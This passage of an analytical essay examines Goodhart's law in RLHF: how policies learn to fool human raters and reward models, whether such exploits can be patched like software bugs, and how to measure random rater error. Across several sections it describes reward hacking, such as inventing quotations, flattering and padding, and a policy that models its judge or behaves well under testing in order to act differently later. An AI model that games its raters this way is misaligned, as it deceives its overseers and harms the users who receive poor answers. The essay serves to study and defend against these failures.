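# Regressional and adversarial Goodhart effects when AI models are optimized against human raters

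## Human raters as a training target, and four ways a proxy fails

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. Developers use it to shape chatbots because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers turn these judgments into a score, and training pushes the model toward answers that score well. Many of those answers are better, but some only look better to a reader in a hurry or happen to hit a quirk in the scoring. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimize for it.

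How much this matters depends on whether the fault can be fixed permanently. It may be like an ordinary software bug, which stays gone once testers find it and developers correct it. Or stronger training may keep exposing new flaws as developers fix the old ones. Telling which is the case requires some knowledge of how the training works and of the different ways a score can diverge from what it is meant to measure.

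### How comparisons become training

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which starts from a language model that can already follow instructions. A rater (anyone whose judgment of an output becomes training signal) reads a prompt and two of the model's answers, then picks the better one. Picking is much easier than writing a good answer from scratch, which is a large part of the method's appeal. But the choice is only relative, and the rater has to prefer one answer even when both are wrong.

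Raters are slow and expensive, and training needs scores for far more answers than they can read. So developers train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a rater would prefer. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each prompt and answer. The usual way to fit it borrows the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

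P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73 percent, and a lead of three raises it to 95 percent. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters until these probabilities match the raters' recorded choices as closely as possible. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing, and no score means "good" in itself. The formula assumes that each answer has some underlying strength, which raters' choices reflect with noise, but it has no term for correctness.

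The model in training, called the policy, now optimizes against the reward model. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. Rejection sampling is a hybrid that draws perhaps ten to thirty answers per prompt, then trains the policy to imitate the highest-scoring ones.

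All of these methods apply optimization pressure, which researchers commonly measure by KL distance. KL distance compares the probabilities that the current policy and the starting policy assign to the same text, and it equals zero when the two agree. For best-of-n, it depends only on n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 1.8 for sixteen answers and 5.9 for a thousand. In reinforcement learning, many developers subtract a multiple of the KL distance from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

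Modern training goes beyond this recipe. Tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, now provide rewards without any rater, and AI judges make some of the comparisons that people used to make. Researchers also use AI judges in experiments because human labels are expensive.

### Two gaps between the score and the truth

A high score can mislead because the reward model mispredicts the human rater's judgment or because that judgment is itself wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates these errors by defining three rewards. The oracle reward reflects what the developers want, such as a correct program, and establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit. The human reward is what developers collect in practice from individual raters working under time limits. The training reward, which the policy optimizes,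 is a cheap automatic substitute for the human reward, usually a reward model.

Exploits that work only on the reward model can be crude. Wen and colleagues cite a summarizer that was rewarded for ROUGE, an automatic score of word overlap with a reference summary, and ended up writing barely readable text. They regard this kind of failure as less harmful because people can recognize the bad output and reject it. An exploit that works on the rater gets past that check. Hurried raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors, and tend to approve answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

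Fooling the rater can also be harder than fooling the reward model, because the policy receives only the reward model's score, and an exploit it learns that way must also work on the rater. This difference mostly disappears when the reward model has inherited a weakness from the raters it learned from, since an exploit of that weakness is likely to work on them too.

Wen and colleagues measured both gaps in a programming experiment. In a pilot study, they found that their raters checked code mostly by writing a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. So they rewarded the policy for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63). Actual correctness correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

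A better reward model therefore closes only the gap between the reward model and the raters, since even a perfect one would reproduce every mistake the raters make. Some experiments cannot measure the other gap, between the raters' judgments and the correct ones. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. This design isolates the gap between a proxy and the rater it imitates, but it cannot test whether the rater is right.

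### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, thought that this combined several distinct effects. In MIRI's short notice *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant counts at least four mechanisms by which a proxy fails under optimization and credits David Manheim with helping to write them up.

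*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the full treatment. It describes a regulator who has a goal G but can observe only a metric M, and who accepts states of the world where M exceeds some threshold. In RLHF, the regulator corresponds to the developer, the states to answers, G to real quality and M to the reward score. By the paper's definition, a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse.

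Regressional Goodhart is the mildest of the four. Selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. In the simplest model, the proxy M is the goal G plus random noise. Suppose a developer draws fifty answers to a question about pension rules and keeps the one that raters scored highest. The winner is probably good, but it probably also got lucky, perhaps because one rater was tired and another liked its opening line. Its score therefore probably overstates its quality, by more when noise makes up more of the spread in scores. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that nobody can avoid this, since no metric is exact. Garrabrant advises taking the top-scoring option anyway, because it is still the best bet on average, and looking for a proxy that tracks the goal more closely. A developer who also wants an estimate of the winner's quality that isn't inflated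 by selection should score it again with a measure whose errors are independent of the first raters' errors, such as a new rater.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a proxy to extreme values, where situations may differ greatly from the ordinary ones in which people observed its link to the goal. For example, among answers of ordinary length, the longer ones often cover more, so raters reasonably prefer them and the reward model learns that longer is better. Training then pushes answers to three thousand words, where the extra text is padding. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In model insufficiency, the learned relationship was an approximation that held only in the observed range. In this example, the reward model saw too few very long answers to learn where the benefit stops. In a change in regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some point.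 That would be the case if raters read short answers carefully and skimmed long ones, so that past a certain length their approval measured something else.

For the extremal case, Garrabrant recommends optimizing less hard, using methods such as regularization (the KL penalty is an example) or quantilization. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of answers, say those of the untrained policy, and samples at random from the top fraction f of that distribution, as ranked by the proxy. MIRI's *Robust Delegation*, by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, explains that if the proxy's average error on the trusted distribution is at most c, the expected overestimate is at most c/f, because in the worst case all the error is in the answers that survive the cut. With an average error of 0.02, the overestimate is at most 0.2 for a cut at the top tenth and at most 20 for a cut at the top thousandth.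 Demski and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to know where the trusted distribution and the value of c should come from.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. Careful research tends to make an answer accurate and also to leave citations behind, so raters come to trust answers with citations. A policy that learns to add citations but skips the research raises its score without improving accuracy. This is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. Garrabrant's test for the causal case is whether the problem disappears when one selects existing options with a high proxy value instead of intervening to raise that value. By that test, best-of-n on a model that has not yet learned to add unresearched citations is safer than reinforcement learning, since its answers with citations are still mostly the researched ones. Where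 selection is not enough, the remedy is to work out the causal structure and check, before optimizing the proxy, that raising it advances the goal.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent, whose goals differ from the regulator's. This agent knows which measure the regulator uses and arranges for high values of it to coincide with what the agent wants. For example, the operator of a public website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots wants to know which is more useful, while a developer wants a high rank. If the developer learns that visitors reward warmth and confident phrasing and submits a chatbot tuned for those traits, the ranking becomes a poor measure of usefulness. Garrabrant offers only two suggestions. The first is to keep the measure secret, which may work against ordinary adversaries though not, Garrabrant expects, against a superintelligent one. Secrecy looks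 especially weak in RLHF, because the policy receives a score for each answer that depends on the rating guidelines, even if it doesn't know them. The second is to pick a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that an adversary has no room to add anything. Garrabrant considers this a poor plan but the only one available.

Demski and Garrabrant add that the four effects tend to appear in order as optimization increases, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. A team that tests a lightly optimized policy and finds nothing worse than noise therefore learns little about how that policy will behave after heavier training.

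### What counts as adversarial

The adversarial category is defined differently from the other three. Regressional and extremal Goodhart concern distributions, and causal Goodhart concerns what causes what, but adversarial Goodhart concerns who caused the failure. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, an adversary can worsen the noise, push the system to extremes, or intervene on the causal structure. Every adversarial case is therefore also a regressional, extremal, or causal one that an agent brought about.

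In a forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a critic objects to this mixture of definitions and finds "adversarial" too broad to be of much use. The critic later accepts the mixture because Goodhart's law seems not to fit any single formalism, and concludes that the adversarial category is worth having but needs subdividing. Manheim replied in the comments that the joint paper had already called the adversarial case less clear than the rest.

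Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial Goodhart into two types. In adversarial misalignment, the agent has its own goal and exploits a metric it knows the regulator will use. In a cobra effect, the regulator changes the agent's goal, usually with an incentive. The name comes from a story, possibly apocryphal, about British officials in India who offered a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. RLHF clearly resembles the bounty. Manheim and Garrabrant write the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's metric, and a developer who trains a policy on a reward is doing something like adding that metric. They had no reason to discuss whether the policy had a goal to begin with, or whether "goal" is the right word for either term.

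Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, defines adversarial optimization more strictly. It requires a victim with an incomplete picture of how an opponent can influence the system, and an opponent whose model of the victim lets it intentionally select the cases where the victim judges badly. In one of Manheim's toy models, the victim sees a noisy measurement of each option and picks the highest. The opponent, who wants the victim to end up with a bad option, can see how noisy each measurement is and steers the victim toward options with low true value and high noise. The error is still random, but the opponent chooses where the victim encounters it. The equivalent in rating would be a policy that shifts its answers toward subjects where raters are guessing. Manheim distinguishes this from "accidental steering", in which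 several agents together push a system into a bad outcome that at least one of them did not anticipate, and none of them need be hostile.

With these definitions in hand, three things that can happen in RLHF come apart.

Training may simply select answers that raters scored too highly by chance. This is regressional Goodhart, and the only dispute is whether it should count as a Goodhart effect. The critic thinks it should not. A seven-foot man is still, on average, a better basketball prospect than a man of six foot three, so height remains a good measure, though an imperfect one. Similarly, if chance error were the only problem with raters, a higher score would still mean a better answer on average, and the relationship between score and quality would not have collapsed in the sense Manheim and Garrabrant themselves require.

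Chance may determine which errors a reward model picks up from its training data, but once developers freeze the model, it gives the same wrong score to the same answer every time, and a policy can exploit that error for as long as training continues. This process is better described as search than as luck. If answers that open with a confident claim score slightly higher than the rest, the next update makes them slightly more common, and after enough updates the policy writes little else. The policy doesn't need to represent the reward model or aim to deceive it. Evolution produces camouflage in the same blind way, and Manheim and Garrabrant count evolution among the forms of selection pressure.

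The original definitions don't settle how to classify this search case. Its effect on the score is extremal or causal, depending on the exploit. Whether it is also adversarial depends on whether a policy under training counts as an agent with goals of its own. A loose reading of the cobra effect makes every RLHF run that goes wrong adversarial, while a strict reading excludes all of these search cases. Demski and Garrabrant lend support to the loose reading by arguing that a large enough search space is bound to contain some elements that implement adversarial strategies, so a system's own optimization can produce adversaries. But an answer can happen to hit a rater's blind spot without pursuing a strategy against the rater. Manheim's requirement of an opponent model seems the better criterion, and it excludes blind search from adversarial Goodhart even when the results look alike.

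The remaining possibility is a policy that models its judge and uses that model to win approval its answer has not earned. If the policy also has a further goal, such as behaving well under testing so that it can behave differently later, this is the case Garrabrant originally had in mind. If it pursues only the score, it fits the cobra effect. Neither paper specifies how much modelling this takes. A language model has learned a great deal about what people find convincing, and it draws on this even when it writes a clear and honest explanation, so modelling the reader does not by itself make a policy adversarial. A policy would be adversarial if it used that model to get a poor answer past the reader's checks.

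Wen and colleagues call what they study "U-Sophistry". The U stands for "unintended", because the developers did not set out to train a misleading model. The label leaves open whether the policy found the raters' weak points by blind search or by anticipating what they would check.

These cases are not ranked by danger. Blind search can produce a medical answer that hurts people, while a policy with an elaborate model of its raters may use it only to write a flattering opening sentence. Readers can't tell the cases apart from the output alone, because an invented quotation looks the same whichever process produced it. They need other evidence, such as whether the policy's behavior changes when someone tells it that the judge has changed.

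## What it means to call rater fooling a bug that can be patched

Suppose a developer notices a case of rater fooling: a chatbot has begun to invent supporting quotations, and raters have been rewarding it for them. The obvious response is a patch, a change to the labels, rubric, reward or training data that stops this exploit from earning reward. The developer tells raters to look up every quotation, collects new comparisons, retrains the reward model and trains the policy again. Few people doubt that this helps with quotations, but there is disagreement about what happens when a developer keeps patching exploits for years.

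### Two expectations

Calling rater fooling a patchable bug implies that there are a limited number of ways to fool raters, which developers can find by testing and then correct. Hardly anyone defends this claim explicitly, but it follows naturally from a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. They argue that deception by AI systems is an important engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release. They compare it with cybersecurity and think defenders have real advantages, because developers can inspect a model's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add safeguards that don't depend on the model behaving well. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about deception in general, so applying their argument to raters is a small extension. Developers often act on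 the expectation that such problems can be fixed, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

The weaknesses that researchers keep finding in raters, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, are also fairly few. These human habits change slowly, so a rubric that corrected for a few dozen of them might prevent most rater fooling.

On the adaptive-failure view, continued or stronger optimization finds new exploits as developers close the old ones. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, argued a version of this at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, where he warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia that month, he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.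 This argument doesn't depend on any particular exploit, because training rewards the score whenever it differs from real help, and a more capable model can reach more of those cases. Someone can accept the argument and still doubt the three-year forecast, which depends on further assumptions about what such models would do.

If rater fooling is a patchable defect, each round of testing should find fewer exploits than the last, and a stronger policy should introduce few new ones. If it is an adaptive failure, testing should keep finding about as many exploits, or more with each stronger policy. Software engineers have faced the same question about bugs for decades and have worked out what running out of bugs would look like.

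### How quickly testing removes bugs

In the simplest model, a program ships with a fixed number of bugs, testers find them one by one, and programmers fix each one without adding more. Suppose there are 1,000 bugs and each turns up, on average, once in 1,000 hours of use. At first the program fails about once an hour. After 1,000 hours of testing and fixing, it fails about once every 2.7 hours. After 10,000 hours, the expected gap between failures is about two and a half years, and there is a better than 95 percent chance that no bugs remain. The failure rate falls exponentially, so a team that keeps testing eventually fixes every bug.

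Real programs improve much more slowly, because some bugs turn up far more often than others. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, begins with a rule that safety engineers have long known. To get a large system to run 100,000 hours between failures, they have to test it for at least 100,000 hours. Edward Adams observed this in 1985 in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems. Testers find the obvious bugs first, perhaps one that shows up every ten minutes, then one that takes 42 minutes, and so on toward bugs that almost never appear.

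To make this precise, Anderson supposes that bug i has its own rate E_i, and that the chance of it escaping t random tests is e^(−E_i t). Adding up the bugs that remain, the chance of failure after a long period of testing is approximately

K/t,

where K depends on how good the code was to begin with. The reason is easier to see from the rates. After t hours, testers have almost certainly met every bug that turns up much more often than once in t hours. Bugs that turn up far less often than that hardly ever cause a failure. Most of the remaining trouble therefore comes from bugs with rates near 1/t, and there are always some of those if the rates spread over many orders of magnitude. In the tidy case where K bugs fall within each factor of e (about 2.7) in the rate, the contributions E·e^(−Et) add up to exactly K/t.

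Going from 1,000 to 10,000 hours of testing cuts the failure rate about 8,000-fold in the equal-bugs model but only tenfold in Anderson's. If exploits of raters follow Anderson's curve, every patch is worth making, but each further tenfold improvement requires a tenfold increase in the total amount of checking. This result is compatible with both camps' views, because patching would reliably reduce the fault but never eliminate it.

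Anderson also works out how much secrecy helps, which bears on Garrabrant's suggestion of hiding the measure from an adversary. Suppose that hiding the source code makes bugs λ times harder to find. If the earlier testers could see the code and later users can't, the failure rate drops to K/λt. But if the testers couldn't see the code either, they did only 1/λ as much effective testing, and the λ cancels. By this reasoning, keeping a rating rubric secret would help only to the extent that the developer's own testers can see more than the policy's training reveals. Narayanan and Kapoor count on defenders having this inside view. Anderson doubts that such a head start lasts in software. Even with λ at 100, the much larger effort of outside testers soon outweighs the work that insiders did first.

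### An attacker who needs one bug

K/t describes users who run into bugs by accident. An attacker is harder to defend against, because he needs only one bug that the defender missed. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* gives the example of Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, and Brian, whose job is to stop him. The software has 1,000,000 bugs, each of which turns up once in a billion hours, so together they produce one failure per 1,000 hours. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year, in which he finds about one bug. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the help of allied agencies, and gets 10 million hours of testing a year.

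In Anderson's example, Brian has found 100,000 bugs after a year, a tenth of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is 10 percent. After ten years he will have found it, but by then Paddy will have found nine more.

The published figures contain an error. At one bug per 1,000 hours, 10 million hours yield about 10,000 bugs, so Brian's chance of having found Paddy's is only 1 percent. Finding 100,000 would take roughly 100 million hours. The correction strengthens the argument, since a defender with ten thousand times the attacker's effort fails 99 times out of 100. Brian's protection depends on the share of all bugs he finds, and a very large number of fixes can still be a small share. He also has no direct way to learn the total.

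Anderson considers a few ways out. Perhaps only 1 percent of the bugs matter for security, but then Paddy needs only to recruit 100 helpers. The critical part of the system could be small enough to check completely, though vendors have commercial reasons not to build it that way. Or one fix might remove many bugs at once. If half of them are stack overflows, a common kind of memory error, a new compiler might eliminate them. Developers who train on human judgments have similar options. They can run a programming model's code against a thorough set of hidden tests, which defeats every trick that relied on raters testing too little, so they don't have to teach raters to spot each one.

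In rater fooling, the training process plays Paddy's role, searching for exploits though it isn't designed to, and the developer's testers play Brian's. The analogy is inexact in two ways. First, the balance of effort may be reversed, because a developer's testers might read ten thousand answers while a training run scores ten million. Second, Paddy's bug is useful because nobody else knows about it, whereas an exploit raises a policy's average score only if the policy uses it a lot. Developers can therefore read the trained policy's answers, see which exploits have become common and patch those, without having to find them before training does.

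This seems to me the best argument for the patchable-defect view, and browser makers have no equivalent of it.

The comparison to a patchable bug weakens when an exploit appears only on rare questions, because few of the answers that developers sample will show it. The comparison fails when the people reading the answers are fooled too.

### Whether real bugs run out

For an economist, the question about patching is whether finding and fixing security holes makes the next one harder to find. Eric Rescorla tested this in 2004 on four operating systems. He found no convincing evidence that the rate of reported vulnerabilities fell over time in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 or FreeBSD 4.0. Reports did fall for Red Hat 6.2, but that result had confounding factors. He estimated the half-life of a vulnerability at between ten months and three and a half years.

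In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter thought Rescorla's data were at fault, because the public database he used did not reliably record when a bug had entered the code. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, and traced each vulnerability back through the project's complete record of changes. They followed 15 versions over seven and a half years and found 140 vulnerabilities, of which 87 were "foundational", meaning already present in the first version they studied.

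Reports of foundational vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, and the 95 percent confidence intervals do not overlap. This is evidence that a stock of vulnerabilities can shrink, though slowly. Half of the reported foundational vulnerabilities took at least 2.6 years to be found. Exponential models, which the equal-bugs picture predicts, did not fit. Ozment and Schechter tried seven reliability models, and only a logarithmic one passed their tests. In that model, the rate of discovery eventually falls roughly in inverse proportion to time, much as in Anderson's result. Under that model, the estimated rate of discovery slowed from about one vulnerability every 20 days to one every 42.

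The same model estimated that 67.6 percent of foundational vulnerabilities had already been found. That estimate should carry less weight than the decline itself, because this kind of logarithmic model sets no upper limit on the expected total. Ozment and Schechter also point out that vulnerability reports don't record how many people were looking, for how long, or how skilled they were. A falling count can therefore mean that fewer bugs remain or that fewer people are searching.

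In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the work to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser, ending in 2020. They collected 263 vulnerabilities from OpenBSD and 1,630 from Firefox. Both programs became less vulnerable with time. But today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors, so the improvement came from removing old faults even as developers introduced new ones.

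### Firefox after the 271 fixes

Then bug-finding improved sharply. Early in 2026 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to scan the browser's code, and fixed 22 security-sensitive bugs in version 148. In April it fixed 271 more in version 150, all found with an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla had also improved its methods, so the twelvefold jump was not due to the model alone. But the code had not suddenly become worse. One of the bugs Mozilla later described was 20 years old, so it was in the browser throughout the nine years in which Shi and colleagues measured steady improvement.

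Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* drew an optimistic conclusion from all this: "The defects are finite". Its security team had long regarded zero exploits as an unrealistic goal, because an attacker could spend months of expert effort to find a single flaw. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, that advantage shrinks. Mozilla reported that it had found no kind of vulnerability that people can find and Mythos Preview can't, and no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. It expects the latter to remain true, because engineers build software like Firefox in modules so that people can reason about whether it is correct.

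Knowing that the number of bugs is finite helps little, since Anderson's million bugs are finite too. Mozilla's more important claim is that defenders can find nearly all the bugs in its code because the code is comprehensible, though it concedes that this could change if AI-written code outgrows human understanding. Reward models already aren't comprehensible in this way. Nobody designed their billions of learned parameters in modules that people could check, or designed the raters' habits of judgment at all.

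Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (May 2026) is more cautious. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. The company was pleased with the trajectory but said it had not yet found all the latent bugs.

Security counts for the Firefox releases that followed rose about fivefold in five months, but they are not directly comparable because Mozilla changed how it lists bugs. Mozilla (2026) listed 31 entries in its security advisory for version 151, on May 19, and 58 for version 154, on August 18. Arghire (2026), in *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*, reported 167 security patches in version 159, on October 27. Mozilla used to group internally found bugs under a few entries, and in April three such entries covered 316 bugs. The May and August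 advisories still contain grouped entries. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, explained that by November Mozilla was publishing a separate advisory for each bug. They warn that such counts alone are not a reliable measure of security.

Some conclusions hold despite the change of units. Each entry stands for at least one bug, so a single October release fixed at least 167, several times the total for a whole month in 2025. Mozilla was also releasing faster by then, so each version covered less time. The Japanese news site Security NEXT, in *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), counted 108 entries rated high, 52 moderate and 7 low. The share rated high was 65 percent, almost the same as the 66 percent among April's 271.

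The August advisory credits five entries, four of them rated high, to Amy Burnett of OpenAI. Mozilla had been running its own AI search for months, and a different searcher still found serious bugs, something Anderson's model leaves out. The advisory doesn't date the bugs, so some may have been new.

None of this refutes Mozilla, because its programmers keep adding code, the models doing the searching keep improving, and a longer list of fixes can mean a safer browser. But six months of unusually heavy searching did not bring the count back to its old level, let alone to zero. A better test would be how many bugs an hour of equally skilled searching finds in unchanged code, but Mozilla has not published that figure. The equivalent test for raters would be how many exploits a fixed amount of checking finds while the raters and the reward model stay the same.

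### What the patchable-defect view has to assume

Calling rater fooling a patchable bug carries over four assumptions from software, some of which hold only partly even there.

Treating rater fooling as a patchable bug requires that the set of exploits stay the same apart from those that are patched. Ozment and Schechter could observe a decline in vulnerabilities because they counted only those present at the start. Retraining the reward model and then the policy replaces much of what earlier testing covered. A stronger policy can also do things that a weaker one could not. A model that writes clumsy fake quotations fools few raters, but one that can imitate a particular historian's prose may fool most of the same raters. Exploits are also hard to count. Anderson's statistics require a consistent definition of a bug, and it isn't obvious whether flattery and excessive agreement are two exploits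 or one. A supporter of the patchable-defect view can reply that the human weaknesses behind these exploits are few and stable, and that those weaknesses should be counted instead.

Testers have to check the kinds of answers that training will favor. Anderson's curve assumes random testing, but real testers prefer some tests to others. Anderson notes that software can seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, and then a second person quickly finds several bugs. Chatbot testers tend to check for failures they have heard of, while training reinforces whatever raises the score, including behavior no one has thought to name. Developers can narrow this gap by reading the answers that score highest after training, since those show what the training rewarded.

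A patch for rater fooling must not redirect training toward another exploit. Closing one security hole in a program doesn't make the others easier to find, but the training pressure that produced the first exploit is still there after the patch. Suppose that a given amount of training can raise the score by 0.5 through flattery, 0.3 through padding or 0.2 through better answers. If a patch makes flattery worthless, padding becomes the quickest way to raise the score. Better answers become the quickest way only when every easier route is closed, whether by separate patches or by one that covers several. Mozilla made a broad fix of this kind after several reports of one type of attack on a protected part of its browser. Its engineers changed the design to block the whole type, and logs from the later AI search show many attempts along that route, which the new design stopped. Experiments that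 patch one exploit and train again could test whether changes to a reward can be that broad.

Finally, someone has to recognize the fault when shown it. Software has its greatest advantage here. Until recently, Mozilla's engineers received AI-written bug reports that looked plausible but were wrong, and checking each one took far more work than producing it. They were much like a rater facing a persuasive answer. A system that makes the AI build and run a test case solved the problem, because a report now counts only if the program misbehaves. A false claim in a summary of pension law produces no such visible failure. An expert with enough time may still catch it, which gives the developer something to patch. If the expert is fooled too, the answer enters the training data as a good one.

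## Measuring how much of the gap is random rater error

Some of the gap between an answer's score and its quality comes only from raters' inconsistency. This part appears even when the policy hasn't learned to exploit raters, so it makes sense to measure and subtract it before looking for exploits. Otherwise, a developer will mistake random error for exploitation.

### What a high score is worth

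Suppose an answer's score S is its true quality X plus an error Z, and the error has nothing to do with the quality. Gao and colleagues prove that if X and Z both follow normal distributions, the average quality of answers with score s is

E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

The fraction at the end is the regression slope, the average rise in quality for each extra point of score. It equals the covariance of X and S divided by the variance of S. Since X and Z are independent, the covariance is Var(X), and the variance of S is Var(X) + Var(Z).

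If true quality X and rater error Z both average zero, with Var(X) = 1 and Var(Z) = 0.25, the slope is 1/1.25, or 0.8. The expected true quality is then 2.4 at a score of 3 and 3.2 at a score of 4, so the shortfall grows from 0.6 to 0.8 even as quality rises. Because both variances are positive, the slope is always between 0 and 1, and expected quality never falls as the score rises. If a developer sees quality fall as scores rise, something other than random rater error is contributing.

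The result doesn't depend on quality being normal. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows that with normal error, the slope at score s equals Var(X | S = s)/Var(Z), whatever the distribution of quality. Since a variance can't be negative, neither can the slope. In the example, the variance of quality given the score is 0.2, so the slope is again 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. The paper extends the conclusion to every independent error with a log-concave density, meaning one whose logarithm never curves upward.

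Raters usually choose between two answers instead of giving scores, but a developer can still estimate the slope from how often they agree. If two raters have independent normal errors of the same size, they pick the same answer with probability 1/2 + arcsin(b)/π, where b is the slope for a single rater. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) puts typical agreement between human raters at 60 to 75 percent. That corresponds to a slope between about 0.31 and 0.71, so about 30 to 70 percent of a single rater's high score would be luck.

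### Adding raters until the gap closes

Averaging several raters' scores shrinks independent errors. With four raters, Var(Z) falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, the slope rises to 0.94, and a score of 3 predicts a quality of about 2.82.

Real raters share training, guidelines and deadlines, so they also share mistakes. Suppose half of the error variance is common to all of them. Averaging four raters then leaves an error variance of 0.125 + 0.125/4, or about 0.156, and an average score of 3 predicts a true quality of only about 2.59. Adding more raters reduces only the individual part of the error, so the prediction can't rise above about 2.67.

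The same arithmetic applies to best-of-n. The last two columns show how far, on average, the winner's score exceeds its true quality when raters choose the best of sixteen answers.

| Raters averaged | Quality at score 3, independent errors | Quality at score 3, half shared | Best-of-16 gap, independent errors | Best-of-16 gap, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
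| 4 | 2.82 | 2.59 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| 16 | 2.95 | 2.65 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| No limit | 3.00 | 2.67 | 0 | 0.21 |

A developer can test how much of the gap between score and quality is random rater error by drawing sixteen answers to each of a few hundred prompts and having many raters score them separately. The developer picks the highest-scoring answer to each prompt using one rater's scores, then the average of four raters, then the average of sixteen. Each time, specialists with plenty of time judge the quality of the chosen answers. If the gap shrinks toward zero as raters are added, it was random error. If it levels off, the raters are making the same mistakes, and the remaining gap is the part that more raters can't fix.

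The specialists are essential because shared errors make raters agree more often, so they look more reliable without being more accurate. In the example, raters with independent errors pick the same answer about 80 percent of the time, and raters who share half their error variance do so about 86 percent of the time, although individual raters are equally accurate in both groups.

Some disagreement between raters comes from different preferences, not error. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out that raters differ in expertise, attention and values, and that treating them as interchangeable can bias the reward estimate. Statisticians often give each rater a reliability β that multiplies the difference in scores in the Bradley–Terry formula. A rater with a β of 0.3 prefers an answer that leads by one point only 57 percent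 of the time, compared with 73 percent for a rater with a β of 1. Weighting raters this way helps with carelessness, but it doesn't help if most of the pool likes short answers and the chatbot's users want long ones. Adding raters from the same pool would only measure that pool's taste more precisely.

The loss from random error is limited, but developers can't patch it away because it doesn't come from a particular exploit. The overrated answers share no phrase or habit that a new rubric could forbid, since one may have had a generous rater and another a distracted one. Gao and colleagues similarly conclude that, under their assumptions, retraining the reward model on fresh feedback partway through reduces other losses but not the regressional one. The only way to reduce it is to use more careful raters or more of them.

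Random rater error would keep producing overrated answers even if the policy never learned anything. An auditor who still finds them after every patch therefore can't treat that alone as evidence for the adaptive-failure view. The auditor also needs to check whether the overrated answers resemble each other.

### When extreme errors are common

Quality keeps rising with the score only if large errors are rare enough. This is because the quality expected at a given high score depends on how much more likely an excellent answer (quality 1) is to receive that score than a worthless one (quality 0).

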